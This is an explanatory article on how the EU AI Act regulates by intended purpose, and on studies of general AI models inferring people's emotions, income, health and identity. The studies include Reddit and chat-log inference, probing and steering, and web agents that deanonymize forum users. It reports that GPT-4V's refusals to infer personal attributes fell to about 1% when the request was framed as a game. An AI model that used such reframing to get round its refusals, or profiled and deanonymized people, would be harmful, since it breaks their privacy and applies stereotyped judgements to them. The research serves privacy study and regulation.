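# Purpose-based AI regulation and general-purpose models that infer emotion, creditworthiness or health incidentally

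## What does it mean to regulate AI by its intended purpose?

Purpose-based regulation of artificial intelligence ties the legal duties on an AI system to the use its maker intends for it. In the European Union, a program sold to rank loan applicants is heavily regulated, while one sold to rank holiday photographs is not, even if the two share most of their code. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is largely based on this approach, and EU medical device law also relies on it. The approach suits products with a single purpose, but general assistants such as ChatGPT or Gemini have many uses, and they may infer a person's mood, finances or health in an ordinary conversation. The law regulates all of these inferences when a specialised product makes them.

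### From product safety to Article 3(12)

European product law has long started from what a manufacturer says a product is for, and also considers how people will predictably misuse it, such as by standing on a stool sold as a seat. The Commission's guide to EU product rules, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), has a section on intended use and foreseeable misuse. The AI Act adopts this approach, along with much of the wording of a 2008 EU decision that serves as a template for product legislation. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the law firm Taylor Wessing observed that the reliance on intended purpose was nothing new.

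Article 3(12) of the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends for the system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as set out in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales material, statements and technical documentation. (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands.) All of these sources come from the provider, and the definition does not include what the system can do or how customers actually use it. However, advertising counts as evidence alongside the manual, which limits the provider's control over the intended purpose. A company that sells an app as a stress detector will struggle to argue that it is a wellness diary because the small print describes it as one.

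Article 3(13) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The term does not imply malice.

Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse apply at different stages, which matters a good deal for general assistants. A system's intended purpose determines whether it enters the Act's heavily regulated class. Foreseeable misuse becomes relevant mainly afterwards, because Article 9 requires the provider of a system already in that class to evaluate the risks of its misuse as well as of its proper use. A provider whose system never entered the class has no Article 9 duty to consider misuse, however predictable.

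### How the Act sorts systems and models

The Act's strictest tier is the list of prohibited practices in Article 5. They include social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Purpose partly determines what even these bans cover. A provider breaks the emotion rule by putting a system into service "for this specific purpose", while an employer or school can break it just by using a system to infer emotions. The ban on manipulative techniques doesn't depend on purpose alone, because it covers systems with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.

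Next come high-risk systems, which are legal but carry most of the Act's duties. Article 6 sets two routes into the class.

- The first runs through Annex I, a list of existing product laws covering toys, lifts, medical devices and so on. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body to assess it before sale.
- The second runs through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, from critical infrastructure to the courts. It includes emotion recognition, the evaluation of a person's creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Nearly every entry begins with some form of the words "AI systems intended to be used".

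The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, design for human oversight, assess the system's conformity with the Act before sale and affix the CE marking. Intended purpose matters at each step. For example, the data must be representative in view of that purpose, and the Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve it.

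Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk, for instance because the provider intends them only for a narrow procedural task or to prepare an assessment that someone else will make. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health or economic situation, so an Annex III system that evaluates individuals will usually stay high-risk.

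The Act imposes only transparency duties, set out in Article 50, on systems below the high-risk class. Providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way. Anyone operating an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. The Act imposes almost no duties for systems that none of these rules cover.

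The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately, in Chapter V, which was missing from the Commission's 2021 proposal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Providers of these models must document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have further duties.

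The split depends on the difference between a model and a system, terms that people often use interchangeably. A general-purpose AI model is a trained network that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product that is built on such a model and can still serve a variety of purposes. For example, ChatGPT is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models. Only a system can be high-risk. The Chapter V duties therefore apply to a model regardless of its intended use, and they do not determine whether a given assistant belongs in Annex III.

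The Act also divides responsibility between companies. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, as a bank does when its staff work with an AI assistant bought from another company. The definition of deployer excludes people using AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so someone chatting with an assistant at home has no obligations under the Act.

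A change of purpose can also shift these roles. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If the bank starts using its assistant to score loan applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then hand over information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers were not to convert its product into a high-risk system.

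### The 2026 amendment and the dates now in force

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their original start dates of 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
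| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans on sexual imagery; marking duty for generative systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

The Official Journal text dates Parliament's position on the amendment to 16 June 2026, the Council's decision to 29 June and the signature to 8 July, with publication on 24 July and entry into force on 27 July. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as the date the legislators adopted the amendment, but this looks like a mistake, because Parliament's own record of the vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also gives 16 June.

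The delay happened because companies were supposed to show compliance by following technical standards that did not yet exist. According to the European Parliament timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Many member states were also late in setting up their supervisory authorities.

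A high-risk system that reaches the market before its duties take effect is also exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Makers of general assistants replace the underlying model every few months, so how much they benefit from this exemption depends on what counts as a significant change.

The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks these bans if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design or capabilities and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law, give refusal training, content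 filters and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A general image generator can therefore be illegal to sell even if nobody intended it to produce such material. The amendment added no comparable clause for systems that infer emotion, creditworthiness or health.

### Why purpose appeals to lawmakers

Product safety law requires checks before a product is sold, when there are no users, complaints or harm to examine. A test based on intended purpose works at that stage because it needs only the plan for the product and its documents. The company knows which class its product is in before it spends money on compliance, and an inspector can start from the brochure and the manual without first probing the software. A test based on actual use or injury would come too late to prevent harm.

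Regulating by purpose also helps keep the regulatory burden proportionate. Recital 52, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 52*, bases the Annex III class on how severe and how probable the harm is, given a system's intended purpose, within areas fixed in advance. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) calls the scope of the high-risk uses "limited and proportionate". Concern for proportionality also shaped the Omnibus, whose drafters worried that the old definition of a safety component covered too many products. They narrowed it by making the provider's intended purpose decide what counts as a safety function, but kept components whose failure would endanger people.

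Classification by purpose also does not depend on the technique used. A credit scorer built on a small statistical model and one built on a large language model fall under the same entry of Annex III, provided both meet the Act's broad definition of an AI system. If lawmakers had tied the duties to a particular architecture in 2021, they would have had to start again by 2023.

Taylor Wessing reported an early complaint that the same product could count as high-risk or ordinary AI depending on the case, and that a provider who classified it wrongly could face heavy fines or a sales ban. The varying classification is hardly an objection, since the same software can be harmless in one setting and used to decide someone's mortgage application in another, and a purpose test exists to distinguish the two. The provider's risk of misclassifying the product is a more serious problem, though it is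 tolerable for a company that knows what its product is for.

### Where a general assistant strains the test

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, providers should describe a system's intended use clearly enough to leave no doubt about its scope and, where the system serves many contexts, describe those too. This is easy for a tool that screens job applications, but no provider can list every context in which people might use a general assistant. The provider can write something like "helps with everyday questions", which is too broad to define a scope, or it can list what the assistant is not for. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already doing the latter, excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to reduce their regulatory exposure. Under the draft, a bare exclusion would not be enough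 if the rest of the provider's marketing contradicted it.

The legislators knew that general assistants could end up being put to regulated uses. Recital 85, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, provides that general-purpose systems may be used as high-risk systems by themselves or as components of others. But it addresses cases where another company puts the system to a regulated use. The rules on changed purpose give a workable answer in those cases, but the question is harder when no second company is involved.

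A user might tell a general assistant about missing work, upload a bank statement and mention being constantly thirsty. The assistant might respond in a consoling tone, call a loan unwise and suggest a test for diabetes, even though nobody involved has bought or built an emotion detector, a credit scorer or a diagnostic tool.

If specialised products had done the same three jobs, each would have been subject to its own rules. Software sold to detect distress in a caller's voice is an emotion recognition system under Annex III, and its deployer must tell callers about it. Annex III also covers a lender's tool for judging whether an applicant can repay. An app sold to suggest diagnoses from symptoms is likely to be a medical device, and may then be high-risk under Annex I. The assistant, however, made incidental inferences, which are conclusions about a person that a general-purpose model draws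 while doing something else.

The Act's terms fit this case badly. If the provider describes its product as an everyday assistant and advertises nothing medical or financial, then diagnosing diabetes is not its intended purpose on a plain reading of Article 3(12). But it is odd to call the conversation misuse, because the user talked to the assistant as the provider intended. Both definitions classify uses of a system, but the diagnosis that needs classifying is a conclusion the model reached during a permitted use.

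There is also no deployer to share the responsibility, since the user is at home. Any duties therefore fall on the provider, which must tell the user that the assistant is a machine, meet the Chapter V duties if it also makes the model, and comply with data protection law, which the Act leaves in place. If a regulator took up the case, it would probably be the Commission's AI Office. Under the European Parliament and Council amendment, that office exclusively supervises, with some exceptions, systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying general-purpose model, as is the case for most of the best-known assistants.

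## What can general models infer about a person from ordinary text and images?

Researchers usually study this by giving a general model text or a photo that a person produced for another reason, then asking for the person's age, income, home town or personality. This measures elicited inference, which is inference the model makes on request. Testing whether models draw the same conclusions unprompted requires other experiments. General models are inexpensive to use for this task and often accurate, but accuracy varies widely between attributes. Income, the attribute closest to creditworthiness, is among the hardest to infer.

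### Reddit comments and photographs

Much of the later work follows the design of *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 520 public profiles from Reddit, where people post under pseudonyms, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They asked nine language models to infer eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, relationship status and income. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre. GPT-4 did best overall. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time.

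Labeling the profiles by hand took about 112 hours. By the paper's estimate, the models did the work for a hundredth of the money and in 1/240 of the time. An investigator could have reached most of the same conclusions, but few people would pay one to read thousands of strangers' comments.

The 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers, since nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true. The researchers read each profile, recorded what they could infer and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. Unlike the models, they could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from. They then scored the models on the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3. If the reader and GPT-4 both take a woman who posts about engines for a man, the mistake counts as a correct answer. The labels also cover only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible answers (eight attributes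 for 520 people). The score excludes the rest, where the human readers mostly found too little to go on.

After a commercial anonymisation tool had removed details such as places, ages and employers from the comments, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, down from 86%. The models might have memorised the comments, which were old and public, but the researchers checked for this and found only a few common links and quotations.

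Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, repeated the exercise with photographs from Reddit. They chose pictures of rooms and objects, and under a tenth of their 554 labels came from images showing any part of a person. In a typical case, the model recognises a Green Bay Packers logo on a dormitory wall and gives the location as Wisconsin. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, was right 77.6% of the time. It processed the whole set in five minutes for $12, while human labelling took 40 hours and cost about $1,400. The researchers again did the labelling themselves, but this time they dropped any label that the poster's last 100 comments contradicted.

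When Tömekçe and colleagues directly asked GPT-4V to infer personal attributes from images, it refused more than half the time and got only 20.6% right. Presenting the request as a game cut refusals to about 1%, so the safety training of that period had suppressed the answers without removing the ability. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) uses a set of cooperating models to infer traits, including health and psychology, from a whole collection of pictures of one person's life.

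### Personality

Personality inferences can be tested more cleanly, because the person can fill in a questionnaire. Psychologists commonly measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 infer these traits from the last 200 status updates of each of 1,000 Facebook users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. The models' scores correlated with the users' questionnaire scores at 0.29 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The models' scores therefore account for about 8% of the variation between people (0.29 squared).

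That is a low correlation, but programs trained specifically for the task had reached only about 0.37. For 68 of the users, Peters and Matz also had ratings from Facebook friends. These correlated with the users' own answers at only 0.30, so the models were about as accurate as friends.

Newer models have not clearly improved on this. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 and a compact version of DeepSeek-R1 on recorded interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. No model's score for any trait correlated with the questionnaire above 0.25. Yet the answers were very stable, and in three runs with a related small model, the conscientiousness scores agreed perfectly. A company that checked such a tool only by running it twice could therefore mistake consistency for accuracy.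 The study may somewhat understate what models can do, since its questionnaire had only ten items and none of the models was the strongest available.

Accuracy also depends on how the conversation is conducted. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a GPT-4 chatbot's personality inferences reached an average correlation of 0.44 when it was told to get people to talk about themselves, compared with 0.22 in a more natural chat.

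In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) assembled the largest collection of real chats with personality scores, 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to classify each person into one of three levels on each trait. This tests what personality information chat logs contain, but only indirectly tests what an assistant would conclude if asked. The trained model beat chance for some traits and topics but not all. In *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that accuracy reached 61%, rose with longer histories and was weak for conscientiousness. In the interviews that Zhu and colleagues studied, however, the models inferred conscientiousness best. Because results vary this much, it would be rash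 to rely on any one trait score.

### Complete chat histories

Reddit posts are public and mostly short, whereas an assistant's logs may cover months of someone's work, worries and errands. *Beyond PII* (2025) reported a lack of real-world datasets for testing inference. Zaman and Garimella (2026) have since supplied a good one in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. It contains the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's self-reported age, gender and country.

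Of the 1.24 million messages that volunteers donated, 34.5% contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which users openly described themselves ("as a single mother", say) and gave the rest to Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download and run. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a guess such as "female" is right with how many of the women the model finds. A conventional statistical classifier scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so Llama was far better on country but hardly better on age. When Llama identified a user's country or gender correctly, the first 5% of their message history was typically enough.

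The country score needs some caution because a model can identify most Brazilians from their use of Portuguese. The paper is also inconsistent about whether place names were deleted before the test or only counted, and any mention of Lagos left in the text would make Nigeria an easy guess.

Llama correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men and 50% of the women, or about 76% of all the volunteers. Because two-thirds of the volunteers were men, answering "male" every time would have been right for 66%.

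Zaman and Garimella also read 600 of Llama's explanations for its guesses. Llama treated technical questions as evidence that the writer was a man, technical skill or fluent English as evidence that the writer was American or British, and contemporary interests as evidence of youth. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but Llama's errors were consistent with these stereotypes. It misidentified 165 of the 360 women as men, failed to identify nearly half of the Pakistanis, and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. In a sample of mostly young men, a model that relies on stereotypes can have respectable average accuracy and still be wrong about nearly everyone who doesn't fit them.

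The data for 212 of the Indian volunteers also included income, education, religion and voting preference, along with Google and YouTube histories. From ChatGPT logs, the model scored 0.78 on education, 0.56 on income and 0.52 on voting. It scored slightly higher on income, 0.62, from Google searches. Chat logs can therefore reveal personal attributes, as older kinds of behavioural data can. Even passive traces can be informative. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that ordinary language models can infer private attributes from the advertisements a platform has shown someone.

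### Mental health in simulated conversations

In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) used a newer model and studied health directly, but they simulated the conversations. They drew 240 profiles from an American national health survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, with instructions to be brief and guarded about private facts, while GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that could not see the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript and tried to infer 21 attributes, with up to three guesses for each.

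The model's first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. Both figures count only the attributes it tried to guess, about nine per conversation. Its first guesses recovered about a third of the whole profile. The three-guess figure is also inflated because one attribute, the person's score on a distress scale, had only three possible values, so three guesses could cover all of them.

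GPT-5.4 named current or past mental health conditions correctly in 95% of the conversations where it tried. It was much less accurate about how often the person felt depressed (51%) and how often they had social or emotional support (40%). The set-up made the conditions much easier to guess, since two-thirds of the profiles came from people with moderate or serious distress, and every simulated user opened the chat because they hadn't been feeling like themselves.

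Wang and colleagues compared their simulated chats with real counselling sessions and found about nine personal attributes in each, but in a different mix. The model found evidence of how depressed the person was in 86% of the simulated chats and 27% of the real sessions. It found evidence of the person's sex in 25% of the simulated chats and 86% of the real sessions. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about demographic facts. That seems right, so the study is better evidence of what a current model can infer from a frank conversation than of how often people have one.

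### Agents that search the web

An assistant with a browser can draw on information beyond what the user typed. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 only the X (formerly Twitter) usernames of 1,384 people who had answered a survey in 2018, and asked them to infer each person's age group, gender, social class and political orientation. Every accuracy score was above 50% except o3's on political orientation.

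The paper compares this with random guessing among three or four options, which is too easy a standard. Its "adult" category runs from 25 to 64, and its middle class combines three of the survey's five original answers. A program that always answered "adult, middle class" might well have scored above 50% too.

Memorisation is harder to rule out here than in the Reddit study. Alizadeh and colleagues state that X had already trained its own model on these accounts and that other companies had most likely done the same, so correct answers could be partly recall. They also created 48 new accounts, which no model could have memorised, and accuracy on these was substantially lower. They attribute this to the new accounts' thin content, but memorisation of the older accounts would produce the same gap. When X suspended 21 of the accounts, leaving only a name and picture visible, the models still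 gave answers and were about as accurate on gender and politics as before. This suggests that the models relied mainly on names and faces, though the sample is too small to be conclusive.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents that gather whatever personal facts they can find about a pseudonymous account, without a fixed list of attributes. Naming the account's owner then attaches every other inference to a real person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and sent an agent to search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to answer for the rest, at a cost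 of $1 to $4 per person.

People who link their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most. They also tested the agent on a harder sample, interviews about AI that Anthropic had published with identifying details partly removed. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent appears to have identified nine, with two apparent errors. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves, but the result is still good evidence that combining inference with search can identify some people who had reason to expect anonymity.

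### Easy attributes and high averages

Overall accuracy depends heavily on which attributes it covers. In the Reddit benchmark, sex, location and relationship status together made up more than 60% of the labels, while income made up less than 5%. Other studies have a similar pattern.

| Study | Material | Sex or gender | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Reddit comments, GPT-4 | 97.8% | 62.5% |
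| Tömekçe and colleagues | Reddit photographs, GPT-4V | 94.5% | 46.3% |
| Zaman and Garimella | ChatGPT histories of 212 Indians, Llama 3.3 | F1 0.88 | F1 0.56 |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated chats, GPT-5.4 | 100% (61 guesses) | 38% (8 guesses) |

These income figures come from small samples and broad income bands, and the four studies define income differently, so the rows do not show a trend over time. In the Reddit study, GPT-4 was scored against only 40 income labels, and it tended to answer "low income" where the labellers had put "no income". Still, a headline accuracy of 85% or 77% is a poor guide to how well a model judges someone's finances. Income is also only one part of creditworthiness, and none of these studies tested whether the people repaid their debts.

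### When most positive results are wrong

Rare conditions are also a problem because even an accurate test can flag more people without the condition than with it. Suppose a model reads chat logs for signs of an illness that 2% of users have. It flags 90% of the people who have the illness (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity).

Among 10,000 users, 200 have the illness and the model flags 180 of them. It also flags 10% of the 9,800 healthy users, which is 980 people. Of the 1,160 people flagged, only 180 are ill:

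(0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.018 ÷ 0.116 ≈ 15.5%

In a clinic where 30% of patients had the illness, 79% of the people flagged by the same test would have it. Benchmarks can hide this effect of prevalence because their samples resemble the clinic more than the general public. Wang and colleagues, for example, sampled equal numbers of people with low, moderate and serious distress. Lermen and colleagues gave every target a true match in most of their experiments, and they warn that any guess is likely to be false where matches are rare.

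Declining to answer in doubtful cases makes a model's flags much more reliable. If this raised its specificity to 99% at the same sensitivity, about 65% of its flags would be correct. An assistant that always answers doesn't get this improvement.

A test that is wrong about most of the people it flags can still be useful to whoever runs it. In the example, flagged people are nearly eight times as likely to be ill as the average user. An insurer or advertiser dealing with thousands of people can profit from that difference despite the mistakes, while the 980 healthy people on the list bear the consequences.

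The AI Act's high-risk entries in Annex III for credit scoring and for life and health insurance set no minimum accuracy, so they cover a lender's tool even if it judges people badly. This is sensible because a rule limited to accurate inferences would protect people whom a model exposes by reading them correctly but not those it misrepresents, a distinction Zaman and Garimella draw. But the entries apply to systems intended for those uses, and someone can just as easily act on a poor guess from a general assistant that wasn't built for that purpose.

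## Do models draw these inferences when nobody asks?

Nearly all the experiments so far asked the model directly for the attribute, which users of an assistant rarely do. Users ask about running shoes or a job offer, and anything the model infers about them while answering is unprompted inference. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who has mentioned the Eiffel Tower and asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model gives the rate in euros, although nobody asked it where the user lives.

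Claims that models infer user attributes unprompted vary in strength. The weakest is that researchers can decode an attribute, such as the user's age, from the model's internal state. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information when answering. The strongest is that the user sees a different answer because of it. A model can encode a user's age and never use it, or use it without noticeably changing the answer.

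### Reading and altering the internal state

A language model converts its input into long lists of numbers called activations, which it updates layer by layer before choosing the next word. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers. To build one for age, researchers do the following:

1. They collect conversations and label each with the user's age group.
2. They run the conversations through the model and record the activations, h, at one layer, often at the last word.
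3. They fit weights, w, so that the weighted sum w·h + b is high for one age group and low for the others. The model itself does not change.
4. They try the probe on fresh conversations and compare its accuracy with a simple baseline, such as always guessing the commonest group.

If a probe beats the baseline, the activations contain the information in a form a simple classifier can find. The probe may still have learned something that only correlates with age, such as mentions of homework, and the model may not use that information.

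To test whether what a probe detects affects the model's answers, researchers alter the activations while the model is running, which is called steering. One common method adds a multiple of the probe's weights, w, to the activations, h, giving h + N·w. If the model then writes as though the user were older, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the direction w influences the answer. But a large N can push the activations further than any real conversation would, and at the extreme the model outputs only the name of the group.

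In a 2024 prototype, researchers at Harvard trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model, to detect the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could see the readings on a dashboard and change them, which altered the model's answers. The training conversations were synthetic, and Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) pointed out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that these conversations conveyed who the user was mostly through stereotypes. The probes may therefore have learned to detect stereotyped topics.

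Three of the prototype's developers, Wattenberg, Viégas and Chen, later measured separately how attributes in a conversation change the internal representation and how changes to that representation alter the answer (*What Kind of User Are You*, 2025). They also had to use synthetic conversations because data from real users are scarce.

### Stereotyped topics

To isolate the effect of stereotypes, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on users' introductions, which either stated a demographic group or gave no information. They simulated users who said nothing about themselves and asked for advice on food, drinks, hobbies and teasing by friends. When the topics were stereotypically Asian, such as a love of miso soup, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% for neutral topics. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 24.6% and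 zero.

Asking a chatbot what it has inferred about you is a poor way to find out. When the simulated user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group more than 2% of the time. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

The 98.8% figure probably overstates what the model infers unprompted. The researchers inserted the words "I think the race of this user is" and recorded the model's activations at that point. They kept these words out of the conversation itself, but the words still prompt the model to name a race, so the probe may have partly measured an inference that they elicited.

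### What the model takes for granted

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, avoided part of this problem by looking at the assumptions behind a model's later answers. They call such an assumption a "revealed belief". If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it is treating the user as a resident of Japan, whether or not the user lives there. The researchers trained a second language model, a decoder, to answer plain-language questions about the first model's activations.

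They tested the decoder on PRISM, a set of real conversations with people who reported their own demographic details. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder's reading of the user's gender matched the true gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the true gender 56% of the time. These are weak results for an attribute with two main answers, and they come only from conversations in which two test prompts revealed the same belief. Still, the decoder matched the model's belief more often than the truth, which is important because a wrong assumption shapes the model's answer just as a correct one does.

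Some assumptions aren't based on anything about the user. When asked for a story about the user, the Llama models almost always made the main character a woman.

Choi and colleagues also found that a decoder can read an attribute accurately without being an effective way to control it. A decoder that used one middle layer read attributes about as accurately as one that used every layer, but steering through it changed the model's answers much less. Targeting individual units of the network, called neurons, worked better. When the researchers amplified 14 neurons linked to France, Llama became more likely to give the user's country as France in an invented biography.

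A model can also hold information about a user without using it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which steering a model towards the user's true age group made it report the user's age more accurately. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a newer kind of decoder that recovers user attributes, along with other information that models fail to report about themselves.

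### Representations of emotion

Most of this research uses small open models, because outsiders can rarely inspect the activations of commercial ones. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations across that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They call the resulting direction an emotion vector.

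These vectors also respond to messages that never name an emotion. The "desperate" vector, for instance, was active when a user described 18 months without work, no savings and an eviction notice. It is harder to tell whose emotion a vector represents, so the researchers wrote messages that called for a reply in a different mood from the user's. Activity just before the reply correlated strongly with the reply's own emotional content (0.87) but only weakly with activity at the end of the user's message (0.11).

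In further tests with two-person dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. While Claude is replying, the other speaker is the user, so the model represents something like the user's mood without being asked. But it uses the same representations for any two characters in a dialogue, and they also seem to include how the current speaker might react. They mostly encode the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a running record of how the user feels.

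A vector can also reflect the situation rather than anyone's mood. The "terrified" vector was more active when a user reported feeling great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, than when the dose was 1,000 mg. A company that sold this signal as a measure of the user's feelings would be wrong about this user.

One failed probe in the paper shows how probes can mislead. The researchers trained it to find a lasting emotional state that a character might be hiding. It identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with under 7% by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, and the researchers suspect it had learned quirks of its training data.

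Sometimes an inference is visible in a model's written reasoning, so no probe is needed to find it. In one test transcript, a user sent a confusing mix of technical jargon, and Claude's reasoning considered that this might be someone with "symptoms that affect their perception/communication". Claude then planned a reply that would be patient but honest about how unclear the message was. This is an unprompted inference about health, but it is a single example, which the researchers selected because it activated the "afraid" vector.

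### When the advice changes

Other experiments keep the request the same and vary only the cues. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, used matched pairs of synthetic chats. One chat in each pair hinted at a demographic group, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, and the other contained neutral filler. Both ended with a request for five films. The recommendations changed significantly in 31 of 45 combinations of model and group. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child affected all five models, while cues suggesting a white user affected none.

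With Llama 3 8B, replacing cues that the user was white with cues that the user was Black raised the share of films tagged as racially stereotyped by 26 percentage points when the user also seemed to be a woman, and by 10 points when the user seemed to be a man.

Yan and colleagues then compared the activations from the cued and neutral chats. In the strongest cases, a larger internal difference went with a larger change in the recommendations (a correlation of up to 0.87). To test for cause, they altered the activations along the average direction of this difference, v:

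h′ = h − α(v·h)v

Setting α to 1 removes that component of the activations, while setting it to 5 reverses the component and makes it four times as large. With α at 5, the intervention cut the share of race-tagged films by 13 points on Qwen3-8B in chats with cues to both race and age. The same intervention along a random direction had almost no effect. The result shows that the direction affects the model's output, but not how the model would behave without the signal.

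They also do not claim that a model first works out who the user is. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black families just because the topic carries over. The user gets the same result either way, but in that case the model has not inferred anything about them.

Real conversations support the second explanation. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) added questions about benefits, medical care, law, politics and salaries to tens of thousands of real chats, including those in PRISM, and compared three models' answers across demographic groups. Where the groups differed significantly, the gap in recommended salary between the most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571, about 1% of a $60,000 salary. On yes-or-no questions, the gap was at most 4.9 percentage points.

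Individual chats made far more difference, and the recommended salary could vary by $20,000 depending on which one came before the question. The chat's topic predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. For example, someone who had been discussing a job search might get a different figure from someone who had been planning a trip.

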